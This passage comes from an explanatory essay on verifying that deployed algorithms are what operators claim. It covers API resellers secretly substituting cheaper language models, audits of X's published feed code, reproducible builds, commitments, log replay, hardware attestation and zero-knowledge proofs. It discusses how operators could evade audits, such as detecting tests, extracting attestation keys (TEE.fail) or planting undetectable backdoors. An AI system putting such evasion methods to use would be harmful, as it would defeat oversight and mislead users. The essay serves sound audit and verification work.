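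For one deployment of that previous release, the audit of long answers detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it, and doubling the audit to 400 requests didn't help. Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the two-sample and rank-based tests on short answers, calibrated on the same range of honest settings. With 200 requests, neither test detected any of the main substitutions at 10%.

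All these calculations assume that the service diverts requests at random. It might instead divert only long requests, requests sent at busy times, or requests from certain customers. A tester who sent a thousand requests from one new account on a quiet night would then learn little about what other customers get.

### What resellers were supplying

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer closed models in places where the makers don't sell them. These resellers don't document where they send requests. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. If a reseller supplied a different model from the one requested, the results a paper reports for GPT-5, for example, may describe that other model.

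Between September and December 2025, researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers. LLMmap identified a different model from the advertised one at 11 of the 24 endpoints. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of those resellers charged the official GPT-5 price.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% false-alarm rate, they would expect about one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints. But when Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, it misidentified five. At that rate, 24 would produce seven or eight false alarms.

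The 11 failures therefore need other evidence, which exists for some of them. One reseller's DeepSeek-Reasoner, which matched a version that doesn't reason step by step before answering, scored 39 percentage points below the official endpoint on a mathematics competition test. A model without that reasoning would be expected to do much worse, so the two results support each other.

Other failures are less convincing. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make such a swap. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official endpoint on the mathematics test, a much smaller drop than the researchers would expect from so small a model. LLMmap may have misidentified them, or the resellers may have sent only some requests to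 the small model.

A service can pass a model identity check and still perform much worse than the official endpoint. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its advertised name at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% at the official endpoint. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. A customer would have noticed the problem by comparing test scores with those from the official endpoint.

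Fang and colleagues later used KBF to test 42 endpoints on 11 resellers' platforms and flagged 12. Ten of these were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. One Opus endpoint's answers differed from the recorded answers on 47.9% of questions, which updates or ordinary differences in settings are unlikely to explain.

Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on only one. Cost-cutting would produce this pattern, but Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution. Confirming substitution would require the reseller's routing records or a cryptographic proof of which model produced the answers.

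## What evidence beyond outputs would confirm the implementation?

Different programs can produce the same outputs, so confirming an implementation requires evidence about the program itself. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its For You feed, which chooses and ranks posts for each user. Outsiders can read this part of the declared algorithm, but they can't see whether X's servers run it.

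### Four releases of X's code

Twitter first published the code in March 2023. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 posts, and a neural network predicted how likely the user was to like each one, reply to it, and so on. A formula multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and summed the results. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) list weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. They point out that these weights reflect the platform's judgment, unlike the probabilities, which are forecasts. Other hand-set rules multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else.

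Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted and incomplete but saw nothing to suggest that the code wasn't authentic. The published weights also went out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it.

The second major release came in September 2025. By then Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI, could label posts as spam, violent or low quality. The feed no longer used the fixed multipliers for blue checkmarks, and the checkmark was now an input to a learned ranking model. A reader of the code could therefore see that it might affect a post's score, but not by how much.

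On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository and promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). X said the new algorithm used the same transformer architecture as Grok, and its documentation said X had removed hand-engineered features. An update in May added a pre-trained model and a script for running the whole process, according to xAI's notes (2026).

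The release of 13 August 2026 disclosed much more. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the release included the ranking weights, the filtering code, and the code that trains and runs the ranking model, Phoenix. The table applies four of the weights to an invented post.

| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 |
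| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |

These add up to 0.1083. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, the system multiplies the score by 0.75, which gives 0.081. Some readers concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like.

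An outsider can't check these weights by watching a feed. Solving for the lender's weights required known inputs, but this formula's inputs are probabilities from a model that uses each person's private history. Outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This shows that the published code works, but not that X uses it.

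### Bekavac and Mayer's code audit

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 repository. They did not examine the January 2026 one, which appeared after they had started, so their findings don't describe the system that uses the August weights.

The 2025 code has about 615,000 lines. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take around 1,230 hours, so the researchers started from the finished timeline and worked backwards.

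1. They listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed.
2. They opened the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to those components.
3. They set aside any code that the current feed never reaches.
4. They traced each piece of information a component uses back to its origin, or to the point where the trail left the published code.
5. They recorded each missing piece and put each component into one of four classes.

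| Class | What a reader of the code can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | the logic and the values it uses | the rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | the logic, but not the values X uses in practice | the factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | a request to another component and what comes back | the component that attaches Grok's labels |
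| IV, opaque | only a name | the table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

A single post can pass through several classes. Bekavac and Mayer traced a reply from an author the viewer doesn't follow. A Class I rule checks the reply's age, then a Class III model predicts the viewer's reactions. Two Class II factors, each 0.75 by default, reduce the score to 0.5625 of its original value, unless X has set different values on its servers.

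They found 13 dependencies (models, services, lists and settings) that the live code needs but the repository doesn't contain. These included both ranking models, the instructions given to Grok, and the definitions of its labels. The 30 ranking weights were in the code, but all defaulted to zero. Those defaults would make every post's weighted sum zero, so the real values have to come from somewhere else.

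The third step prevented many false findings. The repository still contained three older versions of the feed, and their files referred to 36 settings that the 2025 code doesn't define. The current feed never reaches those files, and all 36 settings appear in the July 2023 code, so they weren't further gaps. However, the researchers could only follow the connections in the published code, and X may connect the parts differently on its servers.

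Code can also support a claim about what a component doesn't do. One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment beside it in the code, the label is used only for statistics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score or model input in the repository that used it, but they couldn't rule out its use in software that X hasn't released.

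The August release filled some of the same gaps for the newer system, including the weights. But we can't tell from a published weight whether the servers use it today.

### The check that Musk promised

On 15 July 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase. He also promised to invite third-party reviewers to "confirm that the open source code is what is running" (Hall, 2026, *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase. Believe It When Git Happens*). He gave no timeline, according to *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026).

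The check does not appear to have taken place. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see…*, reports that the August release came without the promised audit, and that X held back some material and the advertising code. No public report of an audit had followed by early October. X has instead extended a tool called Under the Hood, which lets users look up the labels on their accounts and posts. Since September, it has also shown them whether a country's laws have limited their visibility (Infobae, *X de Elon Musk lanza función para avisar a usuarios*, 2026). The tool is useful to users, but its information comes from X, so it adds to the declaration without verifying it.

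In 2023 Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. If that is still roughly true, even a thorough inspection might be out of date within two days. Confirming a system that changes this often requires a method that reviewers can repeat for each version, preferably by computer.

### Code review and reproducible builds

Reading source code can reveal behaviour that tests would miss, such as the hidden step in New York's DNA program or the test-detecting function in Volkswagen's engine software. But before a server can run source code, a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that the machine follows. An operator could therefore publish clean source code while running a binary built from different code.

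Comparing binaries is hard because compiling the same source code twice often gives different results, even without tampering. The compiler may insert the time or a folder name, or include files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file.

Investigators then compare fingerprints instead of whole files. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same fingerprint under a modern function such as SHA-256. If five independent groups compile the code and their binaries have the same fingerprint, any other binary with that fingerprint is identical to one compiled from that code.

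The main difficulty is that developers have to find and remove every source of variation. Ken Thompson described a deeper problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compromised compiler can insert a back door into the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, even though the source code of the compiler and the programs looks clean. If all five groups used that compiler, they would get the same compromised file. Using several unrelated compilers makes the back door much more likely to be detected.

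A learned model's weights are another file to check. Because they are data rather than compiled code, they need their own fingerprint. Retraining the model from published code usually can't replace this check, because random choices during training and differences in the order in which numbers are added lead to different weights.

A user can take the fingerprint of a phone app's binary on their own phone, but X and the lender run their binaries on servers the user can't reach. In those cases, a reproducible build shows which binary the source code produces, and other evidence has to show that the server is running that binary.

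### Committing to a rule before using it

An operator may want to keep its rule secret and still prove later that it didn't change the rule to suit a particular case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, 2017) proposes cryptographic commitments for this. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the operator hands over before making any decisions.

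Suppose the lender wants to commit to "30,000 and 40%". If it published the fingerprint of those numbers alone, a competitor could quickly compute the fingerprints of all 16,384 possible rules of this form and see which one matched. The lender therefore adds a long random number to the rule before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody can work backwards to the rule. Later the lender reveals the rule and the random number to a court, which recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If the lender had switched to 29,400 after publishing, it couldn't find a random number that made the new rule match the old fingerprint.

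Kroll and colleagues call their aim procedural regularity, meaning the operator applies one procedure, fixed in advance, to everyone. They use the US diversity visa lottery as an example. The organiser of a lottery can commit to a secret number and then combine it with one it doesn't control, such as a roll of dice in public. Neither number alone determines the winners. If Hot Lotto draws had been made this way, Eddie Tipton could not have used a date hidden in the code to predict them.

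A commitment takes a fraction of a second to compute, but it proves only that a particular rule existed at a particular time. The lender could commit to the declared rule and keep using its learned substitute. It could also commit to fifty different rules and later reveal whichever one suited it, so the commitments need to be in a public register where anyone can count them.

### Replaying logged decisions

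An auditor can replay the lender's decisions to check whether it applied the rule it committed to. The lender keeps a log with each applicant's details, the decision, and the version of the rule. The auditor runs those details through a reference implementation and looks for mismatches.

The lender shouldn't be able to edit the log once it knows which records the auditor wants. To show that it hasn't, the lender can compute a fingerprint of every record, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, and publish that one each day. Changing any record would change the final fingerprint. With a million records, an applicant needs only 20 fingerprints from the lender to confirm that their own record is in the log, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

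Replay works against the lender that applies its declared rule to suspected tests and its substitute to everyone else, because the lender has already decided these cases and fixed the log before the auditor chooses a sample. The earlier calculation for random queries applies, so replaying 598 randomly chosen records would probably expose the substitute. For such a simple rule, the auditor could just as easily replay all one million.

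This check can miss errors in the log. If the lender recorded an income of 28,000 for someone who earns 31,000, the reference implementation would refuse them too, and the auditor would see a match. Applicants therefore need to see their own records. If 1% of the records are false and 300 randomly chosen applicants check theirs carefully, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will find an error. An operator could also leave people out of the log, and those people would find out only by asking for their records.

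Replaying X's feed would take far more data. An auditor would need the candidate posts, the user's history at that moment, the exact version of the model and the settings for the user's experimental group. In the 2025 code, the system generates Grok's labels for a post once and stores them, but Bekavac and Mayer warn that running Grok again on the same post may produce different ones. An auditor could replay the ranking from the stored labels but still be unable to confirm how the post got them.

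If every record is accurate and every decision matches, the auditor knows that those applicants got the decisions the declared rule requires. But a full replay, like an exhaustive test, doesn't identify the program that produced those decisions.

### Hardware attestation

An attestation is the most direct evidence of what a server is running. It is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program the hardware has loaded. It relies on a secret key inside the processor that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

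1. The server loads a program into a protected part of memory, and the processor computes the program's fingerprint.
2. The user's device sends a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old statement.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
4. The device checks the signature using the chip maker's public records.
5. The device compares the fingerprint with that of a reproducible build of the published code.

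The operator could obtain a signed statement from one machine and answer users from another. To prevent this, the protected program creates an encryption key and includes it in the statement. If the user's device encrypts its query with that key, only that program can read it.

Apple announced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Apple publishes the software images for its servers, and a user's device sends requests only to servers that attest to running one of them. The device checks this with every request, and no inspectors need to visit, so this approach would suit a system that changes every two days.

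Attestation covers only what the processor measured. X's 2025 code fetched its ranking weights from outside and sent posts to a separate model for scoring, so even a perfect attestation of that code would not verify the weights or the model. X would have to include the weights in the measurement and attest every service that affects the ranking, which might mean redesigning much of the system.

The user also has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the server. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from Intel chips by intercepting traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the operator has, and the operator is the party an audit is meant to check. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent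 company houses the servers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model or relying on special hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the committed weights on the user's input gives that answer. The user's computer checks the proof, usually in far less time than running the model would take.

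It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but there is a classic example for the multiplication of tables of numbers, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Suppose an operator claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4) multiplied by B = (5 6; 7 8) gives C = (19 22; 43 51),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The last number should be 50. The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 1), and multiplies it by B to get (11, 15), then by A to get (41, 93). Multiplying (1, 1) by the claimed C gives (41, 94), so the claim is false. The pair (1, 0) would have missed the error, since both routes give (19, 43). With random numbers from a very large range, the chance of missing an error becomes negligible. For tables with n rows and columns, the check takes about n² steps, while the ordinary method of multiplying takes about n³.

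Modern proof systems extend this kind of random check to whole calculations and hide the weights from the checker, but they require extra computation from the operator. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and Kang, 2024) produced proofs for several realistic models, including a small version of the language model GPT-2 and Twitter's recommendation model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof under 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reduced the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds.

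These times are too long to attach a proof to every answer from a large service. Even if X could prove one post's score in a second, the 1,500 candidates for a single timeline would take 25 minutes. An operator could instead commit to all its answers and let an auditor choose a random sample for it to prove. If 3,000 proofs were all valid, they would give the same limit as 3,000 matching answers, at most one wrong answer in 1,000. Producing them at 15 minutes each would take one machine about 31 days, which is slow but possible.

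A proof covers the model the operator committed to, which may not be the one it declared. If the model's weights are open, the auditor can compute the commitment from the published file and compare it with the operator's. If the model is closed, a valid proof shows that the operator used the same secret weights each time, but those weights could belong to a cheaper model than the one it named. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the operator has to run the proof on a rounded version of the model, which may occasionally give a different answer from the original.

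A proof establishes that the committed model gives this answer for this input, but not how the operator first arrived at the answer. The lender could send out its substitute's decision at once and later run the declared rule to produce the proof, as long as the two decisions matched. If they didn't, it would have no valid proof. For most users a proof is enough, because they receive the answer that the declared algorithm would have given. Someone who needs to know which program was running at the time has to rely on attestation or inspection.

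### Does an audit need to look inside?

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence an audit should require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model may miss rare failures and can't easily tell why a failure occurred, so they need two more kinds of access. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and details of how the company uses the model.

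Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded an algorithm-auditing company, holds instead that an audit has to find harm, not its cause. Much good evidence supports her. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, switching on the For You feed made people's political opinions more conservative, and the effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The researchers could measure this without knowing the ranking weights. Even with all the code, they would have needed the experiment, because code doesn't show how people respond to what they read.

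The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the lender claims to approve equal shares of men and women, that is a claim about outcomes, and a large enough sample of real decisions can test it, whether a rule, a neural network or a clerk made them. The claim to use only income and debt is about procedure. Different decisions for two applicants with the same income and debt could refute it, but no number of matching decisions could confirm it.

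I think O'Neil is right about most claims of widespread harm, with two reservations. The first is that sampling can't find some harms, such as those caused by the planted deviations that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied. Inspecting the model doesn't always reveal these deviations either, because the same researchers built one that even someone who can read the model's weights can't detect.

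The second is that the cause can determine who has to fix the harm. Bekavac and Mayer point out that US and EU law partly shield platforms from liability for what users post, but not for their own design decisions. So if an audit finds that a feed favours misleading posts, it matters legally whether users preferred them or the platform's weights promoted them. Outputs can sometimes show which, as in the Facebook experiment with nearly invisible pictures. But that experiment separated only two causes, and X's feed has dozens of candidates.

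Musk promised that reviewers would confirm which code is running. Experiments on users can't show which code is running, however large they are. X could provide much better evidence by publishing reproducible builds and attesting its servers, including the settings they load, or by letting reviewers take fingerprints from servers they choose.
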